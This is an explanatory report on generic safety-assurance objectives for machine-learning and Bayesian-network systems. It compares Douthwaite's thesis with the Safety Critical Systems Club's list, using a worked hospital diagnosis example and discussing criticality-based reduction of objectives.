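# Generic safety objectives for machine-learning and probabilistic systems, and how they are adapted to each application

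## What an assurance objective is and why learned systems need their own

An assurance objective states something that engineers must show about a system before people rely on it, but leaves open how they show it. Assurance means justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system has a stated property, which here is nearly always acceptable safety. Aviation engineers have long used lists of such objectives for software that programmers write line by line. Since the early 2000s, researchers and professional bodies have drawn up further lists for systems that take much of their behaviour from data, such as neural networks, Bayesian networks and other machine-learning or probabilistic models. These newer lists are generic. Each covers a whole class of systems, so whoever applies one has to work out what every objective means for their particular system.

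The definitions in this section use an invented example. A hospital runs a program that advises doctors about one disease. The program combines a patient's blood test result with a stored figure for how common the disease is, and shows the doctor the probability that the patient has it. If the probability is 20% or higher, the program recommends a scan; otherwise it recommends no follow-up. The disease is dangerous if untreated, so wrongly recommending no follow-up can cause serious harm, whereas an unnecessary scan causes minor harm.

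### Requirements, objectives and evidence

A requirement states what the system must do. For example, the hospital program must recommend a scan whenever the probability reaches 20%. An objective states what the people responsible for the program must show, for instance that its stored probabilities are accurate for the patients this hospital treats. Evidence is whatever they produce to show it, such as an audit of patient records or a specialist's written opinion. The program can meet its requirement without anyone having met the objective, because it can recommend a scan whenever the probability reaches 20% even if its probabilities are wrong.

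A safety case ties these together in a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, by Kurd and Kelly, gives a similar definition, but also quotes a narrower, older one from the UK's Defence Standard 00-55 of 1996, which required a software safety case to justify that the software satisfies the safety aspects of its requirements and specification. Suppose the hospital program's specification contains the wrong figure for how common the disease is. Software that reproduces that figure meets the older definition, but it is hard to see how it could meet the broader one. In *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network for safety engineers, uses the wider term "assurance case" for a claim about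 some property, together with the arguments and evidence for it.

The amount of evidence needed depends partly on criticality, the degree to which a system or one of its parts can contribute to harm. Douthwaite (2018), in *The Assurance of Bayesian Networks for Mission Critical Systems*, treats criticality as a product of how far the part contributes to safety-related behaviour and how severe the resulting hazards are. The hospital program has moderate criticality as long as a doctor reads the number and weighs it against other signs. If the hospital connects the program to a booking system that cancels follow-up appointments automatically, its criticality rises even though its own code has not changed. Engineers usually grade criticality in levels.

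### What conventional software assurance takes for granted

Textbooks draw the development of safety-critical software as a V. Engineers work down the left side, breaking the system's requirements into high-level software requirements, then low-level ones, then code. They work up the right side, testing each layer against the corresponding requirements. DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software, follows this model closely and sets more objectives for more critical software. At the highest level, it also calls for modified condition/decision coverage, a demanding kind of code testing in which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can independently change the outcome.

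All of this assumes that somebody wrote down what the system does, first as a requirement and then as code. An engineer who finds a hazardous behaviour can then trace it to a line of code, and from there to the requirement behind it. Douthwaite argues that in systems built on learned models, this tracing works only part of the way. Past a certain point the model determines the behaviour, and breaking the software into smaller functions explains nothing further. His example is two neural networks that run identical code on identical resources, one to recognise faces and the other to recognise handwriting. They differ only in the location of their training data and in the numbers that training produced.

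DO-178C includes guidance on parameter values held inside the software, so a careful reviewer of the hospital program would check that the stored disease rate matches the specified one. But the patient records used to estimate that rate do not ship with the software, and Douthwaite points out that their contribution to risk can therefore escape review. He also attributes the loss of the European Space Agency's Schiaparelli Mars lander to an oversimplified model of the atmospheric forces during landing, and says the software worked as its programmers intended.

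### A network with two variables

A Bayesian network shows the problem clearly because its behaviour is determined by a graph and tables of numbers. Each node in the graph represents an uncertain variable, and each arrow represents a probabilistic dependence between two variables. Every node has a table giving the probability of its states for each combination of states of the nodes that point to it. When a variable is observed, an algorithm uses the tables to update the probabilities of the others. Judea Pearl introduced the framework in the late 1980s, when rule-based expert systems handled poorly the kind of uncertain reasoning that doctors do every day.

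The hospital program needs only two nodes, Disease and Test, with an arrow from the first to the second. The table for Disease holds the prior probability, the chance that a patient has the disease before anyone looks at the test. Say it is 0.01. The table for Test holds a detection rate of 0.9 (the chance of a positive result in someone who has the disease) and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 (the chance of one in someone who does not). After a positive result, Bayes' theorem gives:

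P(disease | positive) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.15

The same calculation can be done with 10,000 people. Of these, 100 have the disease, and 90 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 without it, 495 also test positive. So 90 of the 585 people who test positive have the disease, or about 15%. The program displays that figure and recommends no follow-up.

Now suppose somebody sets the prior to 0.02 by mistake. The answer becomes 0.018 / 0.067, or about 0.27, and the program recommends a scan for every patient who tests positive. The code is correct in both cases. It performs the same multiplication and division, and a full set of coverage tests would pass with either prior. This error leads to unnecessary scans. The opposite error is worse. If the true rate among the hospital's patients is 0.02 and the table holds 0.01, the program sends home people whose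 real chance of having the disease is better than one in four.

A prior can be entered correctly and still be wrong for the patients it is applied to. Douthwaite observes that a hospital whose patients differ from the wider population in age, ethnicity or income will supply data with a different prevalence of disease. A developer who takes the prevalence from a specialist clinic and installs the program in a general one would therefore have the wrong prior. Testing the program on records held back from the specialist clinic would not expose the error, because those records share the bias.

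The arrows can be wrong as well as the numbers. Suppose the hospital adds a second blood test with the same detection and false-alarm rates, and the developer draws it as a separate child of Disease, which treats the two tests' errors as independent. Two positive results then give a probability of disease of about 0.77. But if the second test re-examines the same sample by the same method and always agrees with the first, it adds no information, and the correct probability is still 0.15. This is an extreme case, but tests could also share only some of their errors.

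Evidence for the prior has to come from patients, and some of it is worth much more than the rest. An audit that finds 2 cases among 200 patients yields an estimate of 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1% to 3.6%. Put those two ends through the formula and the probability after a positive test could be anything from about 2% to 40%, so the audit cannot settle whether the program should recommend a scan. An audit that finds 100 cases among 10,000 yields the same estimate, and a range after a positive test of about 13% to 18%, all of it below the threshold. (Both calculations take the test's own error rates as known.)

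Conventional methods can handle a two-node network if a requirement sets how far the stored prior may be from the true rate. This gets harder as networks grow. A well-known network for intensive-care alarms, which Douthwaite uses as a test case, needs hundreds of separate probabilities. He adds that developers often cannot say in advance how much data they will need, of what quality, or which structure will work, so they build, evaluate and revise in cycles. Setting a tolerance for each probability would also leave the arrows between nodes unexamined. In his view, the older principles still apply, including the rule that confidence should match a part's contribution to risk. The work needed to meet them shifts from the code to the data and the model, and engineers need a reminder of what to examine there, which a list of objectives provides.

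### Early attempts

Kurd and Kelly were writing in the early 2000s, when industry mostly confined neural networks in safety-related work to an advisory role because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for anything more. Developers had plenty of techniques for improving test performance, which is a different thing. The paper puts four criteria under one top-level claim, that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in its context:

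- The network represents the intended function, or a part of it whose hazards engineers can identify and control.
- Its observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable, so that new learning does not spoil what it had already learned correctly.
- It tolerates faulty inputs, meaning inputs outside the specified set. (For the hospital program, a laboratory value in the wrong units would count.)
- It does not produce hazardous outputs.

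These four criteria are generic objectives, though the paper doesn't call them that. Each states what to show, and the discussion suggests ways to show it without requiring any of them. For the first criterion, however, the paper rules out relying on input-output testing alone and calls for some analysis of what happens inside the network. It also acknowledges that forbidding a network to learn after installation makes the safety argument easier but removes some of the adaptability for which people wanted a neural network. The paper doesn't assess an actual network against the criteria, so they remain a proposal.

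In *The Use of Bayesian Networks in Critical Applications* (2005), Hawkins and McDermid worked through a simplified fire detector with one node for the fire and four for sensors, using made-up probabilities. The prior probability of fire was 10%. When every sensor was negative, it fell to 0.034%, which they thought was probably low enough to conclude that there was no fire. When the flame sensor reported a fire, the probability was 11.8%. Concluding "no fire" at that level would be wrong more than one time in ten, and setting off the extinguishers would usually be wrong too. The network had worked properly, but its output did not support a safe yes-or-no decision. Hawkins and McDermid state explicitly that this difficulty has nothing to do with the network's correctness.

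Their solution was to attach values to outcomes and let the system choose the action with the best expected result, including waiting for more readings. Their sample values were 10 for a fire suppressed, −100 for a fire left burning, −30 for needless suppression and −1 for waiting. Looking a single step ahead, those values favour waiting over suppression until the probability of fire passes about 73%, which may not be what a fire engineer would choose. Hawkins and McDermid name the choice of values as a central unsolved problem. The hospital's 20% threshold is a similar judgement, and somebody has to justify it. They also wanted developers to start from the hazards, tie each one to a node in the network, and derive from it how accurate and reliable the sensors must be. Certification would then need validation of the network's structure and probabilities, and an argument that people can rely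 on the network in its role.

Both papers come from the University of York, where Kelly later supervised Douthwaite's thesis. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker support than agreement among independent sources would be.

### Fitting a generic list to one system

Specialising a generic objective means rewriting it for the named parts, data, limits and hazards of one system. For the hospital program, "show that the model's parameters are accurate" becomes "show that the prior of 0.01 matches the rate of the disease among patients who take this test at this hospital". The practitioner is the person who rewrites the objective and records the reasons for each choice.

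Extending means adding an objective that the generic list lacks. For example, doctors at this hospital may test only people they already suspect of having the disease, which raises the true prior among those tested. If the list has no objective about how doctors choose whom to test, the practitioner adds one.

Dropping a generic objective means deciding that a system, or part of it, need not meet it. The practitioner might drop an objective about controlling what a model learns in service, reasoning that the hospital fixes the program's tables at installation. Even this simple decision would be wrong if staff updated the tables every January from the past year's records, because the program would then be learning in service, though slowly and by hand.

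A reviewer can still question an objective that is badly reworded or superfluous, but wrongly dropping one removes the work that might have exposed the mistake. Kurd and Kelly called their criterion on faulty inputs optional because it might depend on the application, but they did not say who should judge whether it did. Later guidance differs. Douthwaite lets practitioners drop an objective if they can give a clear and compelling rationale, while the Safety Critical Systems Club expects evidence that users have satisfied the objectives and allows them to argue that one needs only superficial coverage. This leaves open whether the practitioner's judgement, a criticality level fixed in advance, or the safety case for the system in question decides that a generic objective does not apply.

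## How generic objectives are derived

Whether an engineer can safely drop an objective depends partly on why it is on the list. Douthwaite collected the ways a system built on Bayesian networks can go wrong, then worked out what engineers would have to show to guard against them. The Safety Critical Systems Club started with frameworks published by others and used one to organise its work and the rest to look for gaps.

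### From error modes to viewpoints

An error mode is a way that data, a model, an algorithm or a development method can go wrong. Douthwaite sorts error modes by what he sees as the three main concerns of AI research: representation (how a model describes its problem), algorithms (which learn the model and compute answers from it) and methodology (how people gather data and build the system).

His main example of a representation problem comes from the intensive-care alarm network, where several instruments measure a patient's heart rate but the true rate can't be observed directly. The developer has to decide whether to treat a reading as a continuous quantity or sort it into bands such as low, normal and high. Sorting readings into bands loses information. Using more bands preserves more of it, but too many can make the model fit its training records so closely that it performs worse on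 new patients. Treating a reading as continuous restricts how the developer can structure the rest of the network, because a standard Bayesian network does not allow a normally distributed variable to have discrete children.

Reusing part of a model can also introduce errors. A developer modelling a Falcon Heavy rocket could define one engine and use it 27 times. But the central booster climbs higher than the other two before it separates, so its engines may operate in conditions that the shared model doesn't cover.

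The algorithms used to build and run the network can also introduce errors. A learning algorithm can estimate the probabilities poorly. If it also selects the arrows, different sets may fit the data equally well, so an arrow that seems to show a cause may not. Once the network is in use, another algorithm computes the answers. If an exact calculation takes too long on a complicated network, developers use an approximation. Some approximations rely on random sampling, which gives their answers a statistical error. If the hospital program used one, a patient whose true probability was 20% might get a scan on one run and no follow-up on the next.

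Douthwaite warns that experts who supply probabilities often contradict themselves or badly misjudge how likely an outcome is. Measured data can also be misleading. For example, a fault-diagnosis system for unmanned aircraft might learn from flight trials, then encounter a different pattern of failures when the aircraft age or move to another climate. He lists 16 kinds of error and cites published work on each.

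He divides a system into six viewpoints to cover all the places where such errors can start. He adapted the method from an architecture for describing space data systems. He grouped concerns by whether they could make the system fail on their own, and tried to keep the overlap between viewpoints small.

| Viewpoint | What it covers | In the hospital program | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | How people collect, transform and store data, and the quality of the result | The patient records behind the disease rate | 21 |
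| Model | The structure, numbers, scope and overall behaviour of each model | The two nodes, the arrow and the tables | 17 |
| Computational | Learning and inference algorithms, and the flow of data between models | The calculation with Bayes' theorem | 13 |
| Technology | Tools, skills, standards and modelling frameworks, and the risks of choosing them | The package in which the developer built the network | 14 |
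| Operational | Requirements, use, environment, maintenance and change over time | Changes in who takes the test | 22 |
| Implementation | Conventional software and hardware, and their integration | The program's code and the hospital's computers | 13 |

The last column counts the objectives in the appendix to the thesis, 100 in all.

The six viewpoints split into 24 narrower views. The data viewpoint, for instance, has separate views for acquiring, transforming and managing data, and for judging the finished data set. Each view has one or more objects that represent parts of a real system in general terms, such as a Data Artefact, Process, Model, Computation or Function. A diagram called the reference model joins these objects with lines. Douthwaite wanted the lines because he thinks interactions between parts may be the most troublesome source of error. For example, an inference algorithm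 that works well on one model may be too slow or too inaccurate on another, even if neither the algorithm nor the model is faulty by itself. Engineers can fill in the diagram for their own system, but it does not support formal proofs about that system.

Each object was examined for the design choices that go with it, the errors those choices could introduce, and the ways to mitigate those errors. The objectives were then derived from those mitigations.

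### From a cut-off to an objective

For example, grouping measurements into bands loses information. Suppose the hospital's blood test measures the amount of a substance, and the laboratory reports any amount above a cut-off as positive. The program gives the same 15% probability of disease to all 585 people who test positive in the earlier example, including the 90 who have the disease.

Now suppose the laboratory had divided the positive results into weak and strong. Of the 90 people with the disease, 70 have a strong result and 20 a weak one. Of the 495 without it, 99 have a strong result and 396 a weak one. The two groups turn out to be very different:

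P(disease | strong positive) = 70 / 169 ≈ 0.41

P(disease | weak positive) = 20 / 416 ≈ 0.05

So the program sends home 169 people whose chance of having the disease is about twice the threshold for a scan. The mistake comes from keeping only two bands. An audit of the stored probabilities would find nothing wrong, because the prior and the detection and false-alarm rates all match the patients.

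In the reference model, sorting results into bands is a Process, and it belongs to the view on transforming data. The design choice is how many bands to use and where to put the cut-offs. The error mode is the loss of information, and the mitigation is to justify the bands and tell the people building the model what they have lost. The matching objective reads: "Establish and justify the necessity of the data transformation [Process]." Douthwaite mentions rounding and banding when he explains it, because developers may do both "silently". (He describes the method in general terms and doesn't print a chain like this for each objective. This one joins his separate remarks on banding.)

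The square brackets mark a placeholder. A practitioner at the hospital would replace "[Process]" with the laboratory's cut-off and then have to explain why two bands are enough.

The list also includes "Establish and justify the accuracy of the parameterisation of [Model]", which covers errors such as a wrong prior. Douthwaite wants a measure of statistical confidence for each number wherever possible. Another objective, "Establish and justify the [Process] for monitoring the validity of the [System]", covers the years after installation, when the patients may change without any change to the tables.

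Nearly all of the 100 objectives open with the same three words, and many views repeat a similar series: show that the thing is necessary, justify the assumptions, then justify confidence in the whole. This repetition makes the list easy to use, but it also suggests that some entries came from a template. For example, it is hard to say which error an engineer would prevent by justifying "the necessity of the [Model] dynamics", so a practitioner who wants to drop an objective like that has no specific error to rule out.

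The thesis also numbers its objectives inconsistently. In the main text, objective DV-1.4 concerns data integrity, but in the appendix it concerns data sufficiency. The appendix also gives the technology and implementation objectives the same prefix, so "IV-1.1" could mean either of two objectives. Quoting an objective's wording alongside its number in a safety case avoids this ambiguity.

### From published frameworks to 44 objectives

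The Safety Critical Systems Club gave the job to a working group on autonomous systems, which concentrated on systems that use machine learning. The group made a small survey and found six frameworks for thinking about learned software:

- A modified set of software safety principles, which Ashmore and Lennon presented in 2017.
- The "Faria stack", named after the author of a 2017 paper on failure modes in machine learning, which divides the subject into five layers.
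- The six viewpoints, which Douthwaite and Kelly had already published in a 2018 paper.
- A Google rubric of 28 tests for machine-learning services. A team earns one point for running a test by hand and a second for automating it, and its overall score is the lowest of its scores in four categories.
- A set of ethical principles that closely follows the software safety principles.
- An outline safety argument for automated driving, by Burton and two colleagues, with one main goal and five subgoals.

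The software safety principles are the most general of these. Their original version underlies the UK's Defence Standard 00-055, and people know it as "four plus one":

1. Engineers define safety requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards.
2. They preserve the intent of those requirements when they break them down into smaller ones.
3. They satisfy the requirements.
4. They identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software.

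The "plus one" is that their confidence in all this should match the software's contribution to risk.

Ashmore and Lennon reworded the principle about breaking requirements down. Their version says that the detailed design must embody the intent of the safety requirements, and it doesn't mention intermediate steps. This suits the hospital program, where no series of smaller requirements leads from "advise doctors safely" to a prior of 0.01. Douthwaite keeps the original wording. Ashmore and Lennon also added a "four plus two" principle for software whose behaviour nobody can predict at design time, under which developers should consider how the software's adaptations affect its environment.

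After discussions that included a meeting in York in April 2018, the working group chose the Faria stack as its basis. The stack has five layers, which the Safety Critical Systems Club calls projections, ordered from abstract to concrete. Experience covers the training data. Task covers how well the trained algorithm has to perform. Algorithm covers the type of model and its settings. Software covers the code and hardware covers the processors, both in training and in use. For the hospital program, these would be the patient records, the accuracy of the displayed probability, the decision to use a Bayesian network, the code, and the hospital's computers.

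The stack covers a single computation, from input to output. An accurate computation can still be dangerous in a badly designed system, so the working group added two levels above the stack. The autonomy architecture level covers how the surrounding system tolerates faults, for example by rejecting a blood result in the wrong units before the program uses it. The platform level covers what the complete system should and should not do. At the hospital, the complete system would include the patient records and the network as well as the program.

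| Level | Projection | Objectives | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Experience | 4 | Collecting and preparing data, and whether it suits the purpose |
| Computation | Task | 7 | Requirements, performance and testing |
| Computation | Algorithm | 4 | Choice of algorithm, typical errors, explanations |
| Computation | Software | 2 | Coding standards and software faults |
| Computation | Hardware | 2 | Hardware standards and hardware faults |
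| Architecture | Tolerance | 5 | Coping with bad inputs, attacks and wrong outputs |
| Architecture | Information provision | 4 | What the system shows, records and protects |
| Architecture | Adaptation | 2 | Changes after the system enters service |
| Platform | Behavioural specification | 5 | What safe behaviour means, and checking for it |
| Platform | Interacting items | 3 | Outside things that the platform works with |
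| Platform | People | 4 | Users, maintainers and attackers |
| Platform | Environment | 2 | The surroundings, and the platform's awareness of them |

There are 44 objectives in total: 19 for the computation, 11 for the architecture and 14 for the platform. The working group attaches little importance to these headings. It used them to prompt ideas and did not try to prevent overlap, and users can rearrange the objectives to fit their projects.

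Each objective states an outcome, such as "Data captures the required algorithm behaviour." A discussion then explains why the outcome matters for safety and suggests optional ways to achieve it. For this objective, the Safety Critical Systems Club points out that training data contains the requirements only implicitly. A data set that teaches a program to recognise road signs will not teach it to recognise emotions, but nobody can review that requirement directly from the data. The Club suggests plotting the data and reviewing unusual cases with experts in the field. It adds that the data closest to the intended use isn't always the best, since a program for British road signs might become more robust if its training data included foreign signs.

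Many objectives also contain words such as "appropriate" and "suitable". The Safety Critical Systems Club uses these words deliberately so that one list can serve many industries, and it expects users to justify their interpretations. Practitioners therefore decide much of what an objective requires.

The first version of the list, in Alexander, Ashmore and Banks's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2019), covered only the computation level. The 2020 edition added the other two levels, and the 2022 edition made some corrections after people had used the list on real projects. It is not clear what changed in 2024. The catalogue entry for the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) repeats the aims and scope of the 2022 edition and mentions no change to any objective. The Club's supporting material, *Safety Assurance Objectives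 for Autonomous Systems* (2024), is dated one day earlier and contains comparisons with other guidance, which, according to its abstract, correspond to the 2022 edition. The web page of the Club's *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group* also presents the 2022 edition, as a first step towards recognised good practice. This report therefore uses the counts and wording of the 2022 edition, and practitioners who have the 2024 edition should check them against it.

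### The "Not Addressed" check

After choosing the Faria stack, the working group matched the contents of the other frameworks to the stack's five projections. The data viewpoint, for example, matches the experience projection. The group put anything without a match under an extra heading, "Not Addressed", and then considered whether any of it mattered.

The rule that confidence should match risk had no place in the stack, but the Safety Critical Systems Club considers that it applies to all assurance and needs no projection. The "four plus two" principle on adaptation was assigned to the architecture level, and the operational viewpoint to the architecture and platform levels. Google's monitoring tests were also assigned to other levels, as was a subgoal from Burton's argument about changes in the environment. Most of these assignments depend on levels that the 2019 edition did not have.

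Another of Burton's subgoals is uniform behaviour across critical situations. The working group was not sure that every system needs this, and left it to the requirements of each application. The group concluded that the stack had no significant omissions.

Burton's list of subgoals is short, but the last one, that the function should be robust against changes in its system context, seems to have been overlooked. The appendix describes it as part of his framework but does not match it to a projection or list it under "Not Addressed". The objectives on adaptation may well cover it. Still, the check depends on how carefully people carry it out.

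The working group derived the platform level differently. It looked at six more frameworks, including safety documents from Waymo, Uber and the US road safety regulator. It rejected them all because they either concentrated on one kind of platform, often self-driving cars, or covered system safety in general rather than focusing on autonomy. The group then wrote its own four headings and ran the same check on them. The architecture level has no such appendix and relies on later comparisons with other guidance.

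### The same mistake under both lists

The two lists apply differently to the hospital's cut-off. The Safety Critical Systems Club has an objective that reads "Pre-processing methods do not introduce errors." Its discussion mentions reducing a continuous variable to bands, in the context of systems that learn by trial and error, and calls for confirmation that the reduction is free of errors. Software that puts every blood result in the correct band would pass, but the 169 people with strong positive results would still go home because the bands were badly chosen. A careful reviewer might catch this under the objective on whether the data captures the required behaviour, though nothing in the wording suggests checking the choice of bands. Douthwaite asks whether the transformation is necessary, which leads more directly to the mistake.

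His list also addresses the prior more directly. None of the Club's 19 computation objectives concerns an individual stored number, so an engineer following them would approach the prior indirectly, through the patient records and the program's measured performance. That makes sense for a neural network, whose individual weights usually mean nothing to a reader, but the prior in a Bayesian network has a plain meaning that a doctor could question.

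The Safety Critical Systems Club's objectives have the advantage when something goes wrong in service. They cover keeping records for investigators, the information the system presents, and whether it makes reasonable demands on people. None of the 100 objectives in the thesis names these. If a patient came to harm after the program advised against a scan, the hospital would want to know what the doctor had seen on the screen. A practitioner who relied on Douthwaite's 13 objectives for the implementation viewpoint could easily forget to keep those records, because the objectives are about functions, architecture and integration. Douthwaite could reply that record-keeping and the other matters are part of conventional engineering, which he places under that viewpoint, but his objectives there don't mention them.

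A third way to build a list is to start from desirable properties. A French working group did this in a 2021 white paper, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, from a research programme in Toulouse. The group considered what would make a system that uses machine learning easier to certify, and named high-level properties including data quality, robustness, explainability, verifiability and specifiability (the extent to which engineers can describe the system correctly and completely through requirements). Such a list has an advantage over a list of error modes because it does not depend on anyone having foreseen a particular error. However, it gives less guidance on what to check in a particular application. A hospital told to show data quality would still have to realise that the laboratory's cut-off was worth examining.

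### How strong the completeness arguments are

If a list of objectives is incomplete, a practitioner can meet every objective on it and still miss a hazard. Douthwaite gives two main reasons to think his generic list is complete. He built it systematically from viewpoints based on a wide literature search, and he checked it against the published error modes and found at least one objective for each. He adds that the objectives could handle every concern raised by his case studies, including the medical one.

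The check against error modes is weaker than it sounds because the objectives and the error modes draw on overlapping literature. He cites six publications for the data viewpoint, and five of them appear again in his table of error modes. A kind of error missing from those publications could be missing from both the objectives and the table. The objectives are also so broad that a match is easy to find. Almost any modelling error could come under "Establish and justify confidence in the dynamics of the [Model]", but that sentence would do little to help an engineer who had not already thought of the error.

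Douthwaite is more cautious about rewriting the list for one system. He says nothing strictly guarantees that the rewritten list is complete, because it depends on the practitioner's judgement. He also acknowledges that he developed the work mainly with aircraft health monitoring in mind, and that nobody had tried it in an active development programme.

Besides making the "Not Addressed" check, the Safety Critical Systems Club's working group supports its computation objectives by comparing them with a list of requirements for a neural-network standard that Bedford, Morgan and Austin proposed in 1996. This is one of the better tests because the list is too old to reflect recent fashions. The group matched 12 of the 18 requirements and placed the other six outside the computation level. Five of those six belong to the levels above, and the sixth concerns the knowledge of staff, which the Club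 deliberately leaves out. The matching is approximate, as the group says. It pairs the choice of a development model with the objective on hardware standards, which looks like a mistake.

Some of the other comparisons are between related documents. Douthwaite and Kelly's viewpoints were among the six frameworks, so any agreement between the thesis and the Club's list is partly inherited. Ashmore helped write both the modified safety principles and the Club's first edition. Douthwaite also thanks Rob Alexander for his input to the thesis, and Alexander and colleagues is a paper whose first author has the same name. This overlap is not improper, as few people work on the subject, but the lists could share blind spots.

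Even perfect agreement would show only that the list is consistent with earlier ones. If every earlier framework omitted the same thing, the "Not Addressed" heading would stay empty and the omission would go undetected. The Safety Critical Systems Club's own work comes close to an example. Its list has a heading for interacting items, which work with a platform without being part of it, such as the booking system that cancels follow-up appointments at the hospital. None of the six platform frameworks had an equivalent heading. The Club says they dealt with the subject only implicitly, and it added the heading because of the subject's importance for safety. If it had simply merged the six frameworks' headings, the list would have had no heading for interacting items, and the check would not have revealed the omission.

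The Safety Critical Systems Club found no significant omissions when it compared its objectives with the frameworks it had chosen. In 2022 it said the objectives had a much stronger basis in theory than in practice, even after several projects had used them.

The two groups differ on whether a system can drop objectives, and each bases its view on how it built its list. Douthwaite regards his list as a superset, so a given system may need only some of its objectives. The Safety Critical Systems Club takes its derivation, and its comparisons with other authors' work, as a sign that every objective is relevant at every level of criticality. The comparisons only weakly support this, because they show that other authors also thought a topic worth covering in general, and a topic can belong on a general list without mattering to every system.

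## Whether less critical parts may meet fewer objectives

The intensive-care alarm network has 37 variables. Douthwaite lists 17 objectives for models, which a practitioner can apply to each variable as well as to the whole network. Applying all of them to every variable would produce 629 objectives for one model, before anyone examined its data, algorithms or hardware. He found it slow to write just over 200 for one part of his case study, even without covering the individual variables. Some variables represent conditions that can kill a patient, while others matter far less. Practitioners can spend less effort on the less critical ones by meeting fewer objectives or by meeting every objective with less evidence.

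### Fewer objectives at lower levels

The best-known precedent for letting less critical software meet fewer objectives is DO-178C, which assigns aircraft software to a level according to how serious a failure would be. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, and 26 at level D, the lowest level at which the software can affect safety. Levels B and C are usually counted as having 69 and 62. Level E, for software with no effect on safety, has none. The number of objectives that someone independent of the developers must check also varies with the level.

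Moving from level C to level D removes 36 objectives, while moving from level A to level C removes only 9. At level D, developers can skip most of the checks on low-level requirements and source code, but they still have to test the finished software against its high-level requirements. The reasoning is that tests of the whole product will catch most of the important errors, and that people can tolerate the remaining risk if a failure would do little harm.

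The European Union Aviation Safety Agency took a similar approach in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. At high assurance levels, an independent party must confirm that developers have met certain objectives. At lower levels, this check is not required and some objectives become optional.

With a fixed schedule of objectives, developers know from the start what they will have to show. An assessor can't add demands late in the project or accept less from a persuasive team. The schedule also leaves more time for the parts that could hurt someone.

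Douthwaite suggests a schedule of this kind for Bayesian networks. He grades each model and variable from 0 (most critical) to 4. The number of compulsory objectives then falls with the grade:

| Grade | Structure | Parameters | Definition | Dynamics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 17 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

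The four middle columns are the views that make up his model viewpoint. The table covers only that viewpoint, but he thinks the approach would work for the other five.

The objectives within each view run from narrow to general, and under the schedule, developers can drop the narrow ones first for less critical parts. For example, the first structure objective requires developers to justify the form they chose for a model or variable, such as a fixed set of states instead of a continuous quantity. The last one requires them to justify confidence in the structure as a whole. Douthwaite says developers who meet only the last one may leave the earlier decisions "implicit, undocumented or simply unperformed", but can still point to good overall performance. He says that well-run Bayesian network projects already work roughly like this, since they seldom evaluate a model in finer detail.

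His case study is a hypothetical system that monitors and treats intensive-care patients, with the alarm network as its diagnosis model. The variable for anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, has grade 0 and must meet all 17 objectives. Patient history has grade 2 and must meet 9. A variable for a disconnected device has grade 4 and must meet one. The evidence for each objective that still applies must be equally compelling at every grade.

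### What supports the suggested counts

Douthwaite offers these counts as an example and has no accident records or trials to support them. Each step down removes one objective from each of the four views, so the total falls from 17 to 13, 9, 5 and 1. If he had divided the same concerns into more objectives or fewer views, the rule would have produced different counts.

The pattern also differs from the precedent, DO-178C. Developers have to meet 87% of the objectives at the third level of DO-178C, but 53% at the third of Douthwaite's grades. The comparison is rough because the two scales don't correspond exactly, but DO-178C gives little support for such a steep fall in the middle of the range.

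A bigger problem is that, at grade 2, the schedule removes the first two objectives in each view. These include the second parameter objective, on accuracy, which covers a wrong prior. If the hospital from the earlier sections gave its Disease variable grade 2, nobody would have to show that the prior of 0.01 matched the hospital's patients. The two more general parameter objectives would still apply, as would the need to show that the network performed well overall. But, as with the specialist clinic's records, the performance figures could look fine even with the wrong prior.

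The thesis contains an unintended example of this. Patient history has grade 2 partly because it influences the variable for left ventricular failure, a catastrophic condition. The schedule lets practitioners skip the accuracy objective for patient history, yet Douthwaite later uses that variable to show how to meet the objective. With an assumed 50 observations, the estimate is just good enough for grade 2 and would fail at grade 1. He borrowed the limits for this check from another network and says they would not be accurate for this one. If the real margin were similarly narrow, a practitioner who skipped the check would miss something they would want to know.

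The number of objectives met is also not a good measure of the work done. Two teams could both report meeting only the last of the four structure objectives after doing very different amounts of work. Douthwaite's sample evidence for that objective consists of reviews of the structure, the assumptions, the system design and the developers' qualifications. Several of these reviews are also listed for the earlier structure objectives, so a team that carried them out would do much of the omitted work anyway, whereas a team that relied on a single performance score would do very little of it.

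The requirements for the lowest grade are also unclear. The thesis says that a variable at this grade may need to meet only one objective, but then refers to the highest-level objectives "of each View", which would make four. The table clearly lists only the last dynamics objective. A practitioner who followed the table would have no objectives to meet for structure, parameters or definition.

### Every objective, with less evidence

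The Safety Critical Systems Club takes the opposite position in its 2022 edition. At lower levels of criticality, practitioners may put less effort into an objective and produce less evidence for it, but they may not remove it. The two earlier editions had no guidance on adjusting the work to criticality, which the Club had listed as a known issue.

It justifies the rule by how the working group derived the objectives, which is weak support. Other remarks in the same edition suggest a better reason. The Club thinks existing methods of grading criticality should work for autonomous systems, but warns that machine-learning components may fail in new ways, or in familiar ways much more often. A classifier can give a wrong answer with high confidence, with nothing to alert the rest of the system. Engineers who don't yet understand how a component fails may grade it too low, and if a low grade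 also means fewer objectives, they may skip some of the work that might have exposed the mistake.

In Douthwaite's case study, one variable represents pulmonary capillary wedge pressure, a measurement doctors use to assess the heart. Its grade changed from 4 to 0 after he analysed how the variables influence one another, because it strongly affects variables that matter for safety. Under his schedule, this raised its compulsory objectives from one to 17. A team that skipped the analysis would have examined almost nothing about one of the most critical variables in the network. Even a team that did the analysis could get the grade wrong, since the method doesn't explore combinations of interactions. A team that had to address every objective would at least have had to record why the variable was in the model and where its numbers came from.

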